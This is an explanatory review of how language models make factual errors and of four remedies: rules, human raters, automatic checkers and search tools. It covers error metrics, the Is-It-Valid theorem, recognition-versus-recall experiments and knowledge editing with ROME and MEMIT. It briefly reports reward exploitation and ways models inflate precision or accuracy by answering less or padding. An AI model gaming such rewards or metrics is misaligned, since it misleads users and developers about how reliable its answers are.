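# Reducing factual errors in language models: rules, human labels, automatic checkers and tools compared

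## Factual errors, four ways to reduce them, and how success is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. One named a 2002 thesis from Carnegie Mellon, another a 2005 thesis from Harvard and the third a 2007 thesis from MIT. All three titles and years were wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the chatbots had searched the web.

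A factual error is a false statement by a model about the world. Most of the literature uses the word "hallucination" instead, but writers disagree on what it covers. OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies it to plausible but false statements. The benchmark *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a standard test for comparing models, uses it only for text that conflicts with the model's training data or the input.

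### False to the document, false to the world

Suppose a user pastes in a document that gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model's summary gives the correct year, 1998. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses this case to show that a summary can be factually correct but unfaithful to its source. Bang and colleagues describe the opposite case. A model whose training data end in September 2023 answers, in December 2024, that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. This is a factual error, because Paris had held the Games in between, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

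*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines the usual terms, faithfulness as consistency with a given source and factuality as correspondence with real-world knowledge. Some answers are neither faithful nor factual. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked one model ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and each time it wrongly answered 2 or 3, even though the word was in the prompt.

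Older uses of "hallucination" come from tasks like translation, where a source text was always available. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definition shifted once models began to write freely, and warns that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. Anyone with the source document can check whether an answer is faithful to it, but checking whether the answer is true requires an outside standard of truth, which Bang and colleagues note can be hard to define and at times controversial. The distinction also matters for any system that feeds documents to a model, because a model that faithfully copies a false document still makes a factual error.

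Longer answers need to be scored in units smaller than the whole answer, or even the sentence. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and that 40% of sentences mixed pieces that a source supported with pieces it did not. The unit is therefore the claim, the smallest statement in an answer that can be true or false by itself.

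### How developers train a model

Developers first train a model, called a base model, to predict the next word in a huge body of text. OpenAI points out that this text consists of examples of fluent language, with no labels marking it true or false. Given the first words of a biography, a base model continues as biographies usually do, with a birthplace, a doctorate and a university post, even if the training text contained nothing about the person.

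All training after that is post-training. It commonly starts with example conversations, which teach the model to answer a question instead of extending it. The examples also shape habits, such as how long answers are and whether they ever include "I don't know". Developers are putting more effort into this stage. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on an international scientific assessment of AI, reports that capability improvements increasingly come from it.

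Reinforcement learning is a form of post-training in which the model produces its own answers rather than copying given ones. Each answer gets a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from a comparison with a known correct answer, from people's preferences or from software that checks facts. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) combines a score for the final answer with a score for each sentence of the reasoning, which depends on whether a second language model finds that the evidence supports that sentence. A model may also raise its reward without making its answers more correct, which is called reward exploitation ("reward hacking" in many papers). All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report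 can track*.

### One biography, four remedies

Suppose a user asks a model for a short biography of a little-known soil chemist. The model makes twenty claims, and five are false, including the name of the university where she earned her doctorate. Obscure people are harder for models to describe accurately. When Min and colleagues had people check biographies against Wikipedia, the share of ChatGPT's claims that Wikipedia supported fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became more obscure.

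A rule is an instruction, filter, edit or logical condition that a person writes for a given case or class of cases. For example, software could reject any biography in which the doctorate comes before the birth. That rule would stop an impossible biography but miss a wrong university, which is still possible. To catch that error, somebody would have to enter this chemist's record, and then the next chemist's. Kalai and colleagues describe where this leads, which is a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers that replies "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors if the entries are right, but it covers only what people have put in. A general instruction to answer only when confident takes one sentence and applies to every subject, but it adds no information about the chemist. Rules therefore require people to foresee cases and write them down.

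A rater, meaning a person who judges or compares model answers, could read the biography, look the chemist up and mark the sentence about her doctorate as false. Developers can train on such marks directly. They can also use raters' comparisons to train a preference model, which predicts which answers raters would prefer, including answers that nobody has read. Raters have to read and look things up again for each new batch of labels. Min and colleagues paid freelancers 15 to 25 dollars an hour, or about 4 dollars per biography, even though a language model had already done a first split of the text into claims. Their subjects all had Wikipedia pages, and checking a biography of a chemist without one would take longer.

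A checker is software, often itself a language model, that decides whether an answer or claim is correct (many papers say "verifier"). *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes a checker that retrieves documents on the topic, then uses language models to split the answer into short self-contained claims and label each one supported, contradicted or not supported. A developer can use the checker's labels to delete claims from a finished answer, or as the reward in training. No person has to read the answer, but people wrote the documents, and someone must label a sample of claims by hand to measure the checker's accuracy. Min and colleagues could show that their automatic scorer's error was under 2% only because they had already paid for human labels to compare it with.

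The model can also look the chemist up. With retrieval, software fetches documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers. A search agent is a model that writes its own search queries, reads the results and searches again. For arithmetic, a model can use a calculator. Most of the human work is done by the people who write the pages and the engineers who keep the search running. Search can't help if nobody has published anything about the chemist's career. Even when a page exists, the lookup can go wrong. In the 2023 test, 71.5% of the search-assisted Perplexity's claims were supported, although copying the right Wikipedia page would have given a perfect score.

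*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) includes three of these remedies in its list of effective mitigations: tools, a model's checks on its own consistency, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. It adds that the problem persists in the best models. In practice, these approaches overlap. For example, a checker that runs web searches uses a tool and follows a person's written instruction on what counts as support. It is therefore useful to ask which human work a method removes and which it only moves elsewhere.

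Two questions help with that. The first is how much human work a new subject area needs. Suppose the developers have made chemists' biographies reliable and now want reliable answers about drug interactions. They would need pharmacologists to write rules or rate answers. A checker or a search agent would need a trustworthy literature to consult and may need less new labour, though this is uncertain. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, note that the procedure *FActScore* used to extract claims was specific to biographies, so other researchers had to build new ones for other domains.

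The methods also differ in how they can use more data or compute. Running a fixed database on a bigger machine doesn't let it answer more questions. More labels may improve a preference model, but someone has to produce them. With more compute alone, a checker can examine more answers and a search agent can run more searches, but it takes experiments to find out whether this makes the answers more accurate.

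### Counting errors in short answers

Suppose a model is asked 100 short questions, each with a known correct answer, called the reference answer. It gets 50 right and 30 wrong, and abstains on the other 20, meaning it responds with "I don't know" or something similar. This result can be summarized by several different percentages.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50 right out of 100 questions | 50% |
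| Abstention rate | 20 abstentions out of 100 questions | 20% |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 30 out of 100 | 30% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions attempted | 30 out of 80 | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | 30 out of 50 | 60% |

Publishers use the name "hallucination rate" for different rows. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is 30% here. In *AA-Omniscience*, a test of 6,000 questions in fields such as law and health, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) divide wrong answers by all responses that were not fully correct, which gives 60%. Those responses include partially correct answers, such as "25" where the reference answer is 24.8. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps this definition.

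Under the second definition, a model that gets 95 questions right and 5 wrong, and never abstains, has a hallucination rate of 100%, because all the questions it failed to answer correctly were answered wrongly. The rate describes what the model does when it lacks the answer, not how likely a user is to encounter a falsehood. Readers do confuse the two. One newsletter item, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, defines the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then reports 54% accuracy and an 88% rate for the same model, which would add up to 142% of the questions. With the right denominator, the model was wrong on about 40% of them.

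Accuracy over all questions doesn't distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two models were each right 38.8% of the time, but one was wrong on 30.0% of all items and the other on 58.7%, because the first abstained more. A model can also raise its accuracy on attempted questions by declining more of them. Amatya and colleagues found that after one training method, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, while accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. Some benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers to discourage guessing. Whatever the scoring, a reader needs at least two of the three shares of all questions (right, wrong and abstained) to work out the third.

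### Counting errors in long answers

The usual measure for the chemist's biography is claim precision, the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims made. With fifteen of its twenty claims supported, the biography's precision is 75%. A model can raise that figure by saying less. If the biography shrinks to "She was a chemist", precision is 100%. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) points out this flaw, which Min and colleagues had acknowledged in 2023 when they introduced their measure.

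Researchers therefore also measure recall, the share of the facts an answer should include that it does include. One crude version counts supported claims against a target, say 20. The original biography then has a recall of 75% and the one-claim biography a recall of 5%. The harmonic mean of precision and recall, called F1, is 75% for the first and just under 10% for the second. The target is rather arbitrary, since researchers often base it on the typical length of other models' answers. Jafari and colleagues instead extract a list of facts from retrieved documents, rank them by importance and count how many the answer covers. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) more simply reports the number of supported claims alongside precision.

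Very short answers occur in real experiments. In the comparison by Amatya and colleagues, the method with the highest precision on biographies averaged 0.4 supported claims per answer. On a second set of prompts, its answers often contained no claims. Its precision there was 0.101 when those answers were counted as zero and 0.781 when they were left out. Padding can also raise precision. Every method that wrote long answers included claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt, and these counted as supported.

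"Supported" is also a weaker word than "true". Min and colleagues chose it deliberately because they think truth should be relative to a source that users trust. If the chemist won a prize that no retrieved page mentions, the claim counts against the model as much as an invented one would. Jafari and colleagues found that unsupported claims far outnumbered claims that the evidence contradicted, so a precision of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the claims are false.

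### What different studies can establish

A theorem holds for every model that satisfies its assumptions. It can explain why base models make a certain type of error, but it doesn't give the error rate of a product whose developers have since added post-training and search.

Training experiments compare a model before and after one change, so they give the best evidence that a method causes an improvement. Most use small models and short training runs, and they measure improvement with the proxies just described. Amatya and colleagues used five published methods to train the same model, which had 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). None of the methods fully reproduced its published results, and on the shared tests none substantially improved the model. This is a serious challenge to the published claims, but Amatya and colleagues ran each method only once, on a smaller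 budget than the original papers, and they say that larger models or longer training might give different results. Experiments with search and other tools also isolate causes, by comparing a model with and without the tool, but their results depend on whether the documents contain the answer.

Audits compare the labels of raters or checkers with a second, more careful judgement. They show how often the labels are wrong and in which direction, and so how far to trust experiments that relied on them. They do not measure how faulty labels affect a model trained on them. Case histories of hand-written rules can prove that a rule worked or failed in a particular case, but they do not show how often rules work or fail, since people tend to write up the memorable cases.

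Error counts in released systems come closest to measuring the errors users encounter, but they are weak evidence about what causes a fall in errors. Companies often change the training text, model size, post-training and tools all at once when they release a new model, which makes it hard to tell which change reduced the errors.

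## Theory: why models state falsehoods and why checking is easier than answering

Four researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech (Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang) proved in September 2025 that a base model trained only on true sentences can still write false ones. Their argument links writing to the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors. If a base model sorts badly, it must also write errors. The proof does not require the model to be a neural network or to predict one word at a time. Real training text contains many mistakes, and the researchers expect it to produce higher error rates.

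### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues define a sorting test, called Is-It-Valid, on a finite collection of plausible texts. Each text is either valid or an error, and "I don't know" counts as valid. Half of the test consists of valid texts, in proportion to how often they occur in the language the model learns from. The other half consists of errors, all equally likely.

Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every text. The procedure labels a text valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and labels it an error otherwise. The theorem relates the result to the model's writing:

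err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last column of the table gives the example of a question about a person's birthday that is missing from the training data. The model has no information favoring any date, so it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. For a single question, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and wrong replies.

| Symbol | Meaning | Unknown birthday |
|---|---|---|
| err | Probability that the model writes an error | 364/365, or 99.7% |
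| err_iiv | Share of the Is-It-Valid test that the model gets wrong | 1/2 |
| \|V\| | Number of valid texts | 2 (the right date and "I don't know") |
| \|E\| | Number of errors | 364 |
| δ | Difference between how often the model writes texts it rates above the threshold and how often such texts occur in the language it learns from | 0 |

Every date has probability 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the procedure rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes up half the test. The bound is 1 − 2/364, or about 99.5%, very close to the model's actual error rate.

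The proof treats the two kinds of sorting mistake separately. Each error that the procedure accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it contributes at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. Now suppose the valid texts that the procedure rejects make up 30% of the language, and therefore 15% of the test. If δ is zero, 30% of the model's own output also falls below the threshold. At most |V| valid texts fall there, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|, so they can make up only a little of that 30%, and the rest must be errors.

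### Why a base model cannot simply stay silent

The bound is useful only when δ is small, which is a form of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days when she forecasts a 70% chance of rain. A small δ is a much weaker requirement because it concerns only one threshold. Even a model that knows nothing and gives every text the same probability has a small δ.

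Training on text pushes δ towards zero. The usual loss, cross-entropy, penalizes the model for giving low probability to the training text. Kalai and colleagues multiply the probabilities of all texts above the threshold by a factor s, rescale all probabilities to sum to one, and show that δ is the steepness of the loss at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss, so training has not reached a minimum. The OpenAI paper reprints measurements that fit this account, in which GPT-4's base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and became less so after reinforcement learning.

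A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the bound, because the model no longer imitates its training text and so has a large δ. Suppose that people in the training text answer 90% of questions and say "I don't know" to the other 10%. This model's δ is then 0.9, and the bound drops below zero. Vempala raised this apparent counterexample in a talk on his work with OpenAI.

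A base model imitates that text, including its abstentions. Asked for a birthday it doesn't know, it says "I don't know" about 10% of the time and otherwise guesses a date. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that clean training text with plenty of abstentions would not solve most of the problem. People write "I don't know" when they lack a fact themselves, and the model lacks facts in different cases.

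### Birthdays that appear once

Alan Turing found a way to estimate the share of facts that a huge body of text leaves out, even though nobody can list them. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Kalai and Vempala used this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* to bound the errors of base models, and the 2025 paper extended it to questions and abstentions.

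The result concerns arbitrary facts, meaning that each question has one right answer which no other fact helps to predict. The soil chemist's university is roughly of this kind. Let N be the number of training examples and sr the share of them that contain the only answer to their question. With at least 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are about people whose birthday appears only once. Kalai and colleagues conclude that a base model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, but that figure is rounded. With 100 million birthday statements, the |E| term subtracts about half a percentage point and the sampling term 1.5 points, so the minimum error rate for a calibrated model is about 18%. With one million statements, the sampling term is nearly 12 points, and the minimum falls below 8%.

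Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorizes every birthday in the data and guesses the rest. With 100 million statements, it gets at most about 20% of questions wrong, so the bound is close to the best possible. All of its errors concern people whose birthdays never appeared, which shows that errors need not fall on the birthdays that appear once. The bound uses those birthdays only to estimate how many are missing.

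### What the theorem leaves open

Models also make errors on facts that do follow a pattern. Kalai and colleagues attribute some of these errors to the model's inability to represent the pattern. Older programs that predicted each word from the previous two could not match "his mind" to "he" and "her mind" to "she" when the words were far apart, so they would get at least half of such cases wrong. Miscounting the Ds in DEEPSEEK is a similar failure, because models process text in chunks of several letters. A model that spelled the word out step by step counted correctly. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, from questions unlike anything in it, and from problems that no computer can solve in reasonable time.

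Invented references fit the once-seen explanation badly, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. An article is usually mentioned on its authors' web pages, in their CVs and in other publications, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues reply that a lower bound sets only the minimum number of errors, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. This is consistent, but it means that a high error rate can never count against the bound, and that the share of facts seen only once cannot predict the total error rate. Follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns provide better evidence for the link between once-seen facts and errors, and Kalai and colleagues say the results largely corroborate it.

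Bhavsar, in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate?*, accepts the mathematics but objects that retrieval and step-by-step reasoning already work around the limit. The theorem covers only calibrated base models, so this objection applies to a stronger claim than the theorem makes. OpenAI itself denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since models can abstain, and Vempala said in his talk that post-training could in principle eliminate them. But the 2025 paper argues that search does not fully solve the problem, because it does not help a model count letters and most benchmarks still reward guessing when the search finds nothing.

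However, avoiding errors may limit the range of text a model can produce. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, and separately Kalavasis and colleagues, showed that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text.

The theorem also counts a long answer as one error if it contains any falsehood, so a biography with one false claim counts the same as a biography with five.

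### Recognizing a fact before recalling it

A calibrated model that writes few errors must also be good at telling true statements from false ones. The theorem does not require the reverse, so a model may recognize a true statement that it would not have produced. This is why an automatic checker could work. But when a fact is missing from the training data, a model can only guess whether a statement about it is true, so a checker with the same knowledge as the writer does not help. The errors in the Is-It-Valid test are also random, whereas a checker in practice has to judge falsehoods that a model assigned enough probability to generate.

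The generation–verification gap is the difference between how well a model judges answers and how well it produces them. People show a similar gap when they can't recall a name unaided but can pick it from a list. To judge an answer, a language model usually has to choose between "true" and "false", while answering requires it to produce a whole sequence of words correctly.

To study where the gap between answering and checking comes from, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught models 150 invented facts, which could not have been in their earlier training. The facts covered subjects such as medicine and politics. One was that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained the models on ten differently worded sentences per fact, then asked them either to give the answer or to judge a proposed one. The models came from four open families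 (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama), each tested at two sizes, one of 3 to 4 billion parameters and one of 11 to 14 billion.

In all eight models, verification improved before generation. For a while, a model could recognize Hoibalbali as the cure for Axzazari disease well above chance but almost never name it. More training usually closed this gap, though never in the smaller Phi model. Control questions tested whether the models had merely learned to approve of anything mentioning Hoibalbali. When asked whether it cures malaria, they did about as well as before training. Asking about a second invented drug would have been a harder test, because a model can use general knowledge to reject a malaria cure it has never read about.

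Davidson and colleagues then trained the models further on about 1,000 unrelated sentences from Wikipedia. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognize them declined more slowly and then levelled off, at a higher point in the larger models. A model used as a checker may therefore still recognize facts it can no longer state.

In the updating phase, Davidson and colleagues rewrote every training sentence about a fact to give a new answer. The models soon gave the new answer when asked, but when asked to judge the old and new answers, they accepted both as correct. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. Nothing in the new sentences denied the old fact. Similarly, a news article about a new chief executive seldom says that the previous one has left the job. A checker that relies on memory could therefore accept an outdated claim that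 the model would no longer write.

### Share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers

Davidson and colleagues could not control what commercial models were trained on, so they used public records from 2002 to 2024 that had received different amounts of coverage: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games, and winning numbers of the Mega Millions lottery. For each record, they asked the models to state the fact, judge the true value, and judge a slightly altered one, such as an index value up to 2% off. The results below are averages over the three sets, with the models on a low reasoning setting.

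| Model | Gave the right answer | Accepted the true value | Rejected the false value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 45% | 82% | 64% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 30% | 71% | 54% |
| GPT 5.4 nano | 0% | 49% | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65% | 82% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62% | 89% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36% | 78% | 56% |

The pattern over time matched the one in the experiments with invented facts. For old and little-covered events, the models could neither state the fact nor judge whether a given answer was true. With somewhat more coverage they could judge it but not reliably state it, and with heavy coverage they could do both. The models reached that last stage earliest for share prices and never fully reached it for lottery numbers. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, but accepted the true score 80% of the time and rejected a false one 88%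 of the time. If two people gave different scores for such a game and one was right, the model would accept only the right score about 70% of the time and only the wrong one 2.4% of the time.

The columns of the table are not directly comparable, because guessing works better for checking a value than for producing one. A coin toss would judge half of all values correctly, but a random guess would almost never give the score of a basketball game. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score a checker could get by always giving the more common verdict. With equal numbers of true and false values, that score is 50%, so GPT 5.4's average of 73% is only 23 points better. Part of the gap between the columns therefore reflects the easier format of the question.

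The corrected measure matters even more when most claims are true. In the chemist's biography, with fifteen true claims and five false ones, a checker that accepts everything is right 75% of the time. A checker with GPT 5.4's average rates would be right only 77.5% of the time. Deleting the claims it rejects would still be worthwhile for some purposes. On average, about 12 true claims and 2 false ones would remain, which would raise precision from 75% to 87% but remove almost three true claims. These rates include the lottery numbers, so a checker should do better on well-covered subjects.

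More reasoning did not help much. With medium instead of low reasoning effort, GPT 5.4 answered no more accurately. It accepted more true values (90%) but rejected slightly fewer false ones (61%). For GPT 5.4 mini, rejection of false values fell from 54% to 43%. The two larger Gemini models barely changed.

Using another company's model as the checker gives limited protection because models from different companies can make the same mistakes. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash both accepted the same false basketball score in 17.2% of cases, 2.3 times as often as they would have if their mistakes had been independent.

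Davidson and colleagues also looked for the multi-verse state in song charts, which change every week. Models rejected a random song from the top ten more reliably than a song that had held the same rank a week earlier or later. GPT 5.4 leaned towards songs from earlier weeks, as we would expect if old answers persist. Gemini 3 Flash mistook songs from earlier and later weeks for the correct one about equally often, which could just as well be due to confusion about dates.

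### Objections to the gap

Song and colleagues earlier found no generation–verification gap when they tested a Qwen model on Natural Questions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Davidson and colleagues reply that such facts are so well covered in training data that models can answer the questions as well as they can check the answers. Their own results on share prices support this. But the theory can explain a missing gap by saying that a fact appeared either too often or too rarely in training, so testing the theory requires a separate measure of how often a fact appeared in a model's training data. The experiments with invented facts have such a measure, but the tests on commercial models rely on rough guesses about press coverage.

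West and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which models produce things they cannot judge well. Davidson and colleagues reply that West's tasks were of a different kind, and call it an open question why the gap reverses. A model that checks facts better than it recalls them may not judge an essay or a legal argument better than it writes one.

The experiments have limits. The invented facts were short and isolated, and the models learned them from clean, repetitive sentences after their main training. The commercial models also did not always judge statements from memory. In one printed response, a model accepted the numbers given for a 2002 lottery draw on the grounds that statements in such prompts are often accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared to infer that it might be in a test for hallucinations. Every model gave a verdict on every statement it was asked to judge, although several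 declined to state facts when uncertain.

### What this predicts for the four methods

General rules apply to patterns, and base models already make few errors where there is a clear pattern to learn. For arbitrary facts, an instruction to abstain when unsure is more promising, because abstaining departs from the training text, which is how errors can fall under the theorem. Its success depends on how well the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

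A rater who corrects one person's birthday provides no information about anyone else's. Learning to abstain should carry over to new subjects much better, since it depends on the model's uncertainty and not on the particular fact. The theory therefore favours using raters' time to teach the model when to answer rather than to correct individual facts.

A checker that relies on memory should help most with facts that appeared in the training data often enough for a model to recognize them but not often enough for it to recall them. It should help little with the most obscure facts, and it may approve outdated ones. Training a model on the checker's judgments could pass on those mistakes. A checker that is given documents can instead compare each claim with a passage, a skill that applies to any subject, including people whose birthdays were never in the training data.

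Search and retrieval supply the missing fact, so they should help most with obscure facts that somebody has published. Davidson and colleagues did not test retrieval, but they point out that a model still has to judge which retrieved documents to believe, and that language models write a growing share of those documents.

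## Case histories and tests of hand-written rules

A "rule" can be a fact, such as where a soil chemist earned her doctorate, an instruction to the model, such as to say "I don't know" rather than guess, or a condition that an answer must satisfy, such as that a person's doctorate must come after their birth. Of these, only a stated fact gives the model information it lacks.

### Cyc and the cost of writing knowledge by hand

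In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which applied if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. Stanford's MYCIN used several hundred rules to choose antibiotics. In a blind comparison published in 1979, outside judges rated its prescriptions at least as highly as those of Stanford's specialists. However, it could not answer questions on any other subject.

Douglas Lenat thought that AI programs needed common sense, and in 1984 he started the Cyc project to write it down. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes the method. Staff read random texts and looked for things the writer had assumed the reader knew. For example, if a text said that a horse entered a barn "while its head was still wet", the reader had to know that horses have heads and barns don't. A staff member would generalize this to animals, write it in formal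 logic, and add that an animal has only one head and keeps it for life. Such statements are defaults that allow exceptions, such as two-headed calves.

By 2023, about 50 people had worked on Cyc for four decades, or 2,000 person-years, and had written tens of millions of assertions. If the total is 20 million, each took an average of about 12 minutes. When Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, tried larger teams, total productivity usually fell because the work became less coherent. These figures come from the project itself, which Lenat led.

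The project also grew more slowly than Lenat expected. *Natural Language Processing* (2012), a survey, repeats an older report that Cyc had 3 million rules after 17 years and that Lenat expected to pass 100 million within another five. *Improving Human-Computer Interaction by Developing Culture-sensitive Applications based on Common Sense Knowledge* (2010) gives a count of 2.2 million assertions after more than two decades. The two figures probably count different things, but both are far below 100 million. The second paper also reports that a volunteer project collected 1.6 million assertions in under five years. This was faster than Cyc's growth, but Cyc's staff checked every entry by hand.

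A well-chosen general rule can replace many specific ones. Cyc would have needed about 100 million separate rules to distinguish the 10,000 most common kinds of living things from one another (a moose is not a mouse, and so on). Its staff instead connected it to the standard biological classification and added one rule, that two groups are distinct unless one contains the other. No general rule can supply a fact like the chemist's university. Cyc's staff did not try to write down most facts of that sort, and the program looks them up on the internet or in databases.

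Cyc is therefore mainly evidence of how much work it takes to write down common sense by hand. Language models now learn much of that common sense from text. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) acknowledges that AI has made great progress on many of Cyc's original uses, such as translation, but argues that the lack of a large common-sense knowledge base still limits applications.

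### Rewriting a fact inside a model

A newer approach is to write facts directly into a model's parameters. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced one such method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where a model stores a fact, they first ran the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the first run, they recorded the model's internal states. In the second, they added noise to the words "Space Needle", which made the answer "Seattle" less likely. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one internal state to its recorded value, to see how much more likely this made "Seattle".

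Across 1,000 facts in the model GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in a middle layer, at the end of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of them. Most of that effect came from the feed-forward part of the layer, which Meng and colleagues treat as a kind of lookup table. A list of numbers called the key represents the subject. The layer multiplies it by a matrix W to get another list, the value, which represents what the model has stored about the subject. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME changes W in three steps:

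1. It feeds the model short random texts ending in "Space Needle" and averages the resulting keys into one key, k.
2. It searches for a value, v, that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the Space Needle remains a tower.
3. It replaces W with W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Here C summarizes the keys that occur in Wikipedia text, and Λ is the difference between v and the old output Wk, scaled so that the new matrix turns k into exactly v. The C⁻¹ term keeps interference with other stored facts to a minimum.

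On a test of 10,000 facts, GPT-2 XL gave the desired answer 22.2% of the time before editing and 99.8% afterwards. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced a successor, MEMIT, which spreads the change over several layers and can insert about 100 times as many facts at once as earlier methods.

### What breaks after many edits

Because facts change, a developer would have to keep editing the same model. *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) found that after 25 successive ROME edits, a model had lost the earlier edits and no longer gave its original answers on unrelated facts. MEMIT showed no such damage at the points measured, and the paper withdrew an earlier draft's claim that all editing of this kind is unstable.

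Longer tests do show damage from MEMIT. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) made MEMIT edits one at a time and found that the model's accuracy on neighbouring facts steadily declined. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 successive edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a newer method designed to protect existing knowledge, had both failed after 2,000 edits. The edited models lost the new facts and became much worse at telling positive sentences from negative ones.

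Liu and colleagues trace the failure to how far the edits move the parameters. MEMIT ignores earlier edits, so in the worst case the total change grows in proportion to the number of edits. If a method accounts for earlier edits, the change grows at most logarithmically. Their own method is designed to leave the model, after each edit, as if all the edits so far had been made together, which keeps the change below a fixed limit.

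In a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, this method still had a 91.3% success rate after 10,000 edits, and the model's general knowledge held up well. However, the model gave the new answer to a reworded question only 49% of the time, and it scored 8.8% for leaving unrelated facts alone. That score was already down to 11.3% after the first 1,000 edits.

Such scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) define their score as agreement with the unedited model. The unedited model should therefore score 100, but they report 15.5. AlphaEdit's score of 8 on the same model is thus a loss of about half, not the 92% that a baseline of 100 would imply.

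Ren and colleagues also tested mathematical reasoning. After 100 ROME edits, a reasoning model's accuracy was close to zero, while AlphaEdit did little damage. They propose, as a falsifiable hypothesis, that a model's internal states hardly vary in some directions, so even a small edit can be large compared with the normal signal there. Edited reasoning models could also begin with the new fact and then reason their way back to the old one.

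### Facts that follow from an edit

If Lionel Messi moves to Inter Miami, the league he plays in changes too, and probably his country of residence. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark of 5,000 edits that tests whether changing one fact in a model also updates the facts that follow from it. Existing editing methods changed the target fact but often did not update the related ones. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best.

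Newer methods have not solved this. *SUIT* (2025) tested three methods on 100 RippleEdits edits about well-known subjects. On logical consequences, such as that if A is B's sibling, B is A's sibling, MEMIT scored 19%, AlphaEdit 21% and the paper's own method 26%. All three scored zero on one type of two-step question. For example, after an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, the question might ask for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince. The correct answer is the name the edit inserted.

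The other scores may be too high. *PropMEND* (2025) found that the answers to 31.9% of the test questions about consequences appeared word for word in the edit, so a model could get those questions right by copying.

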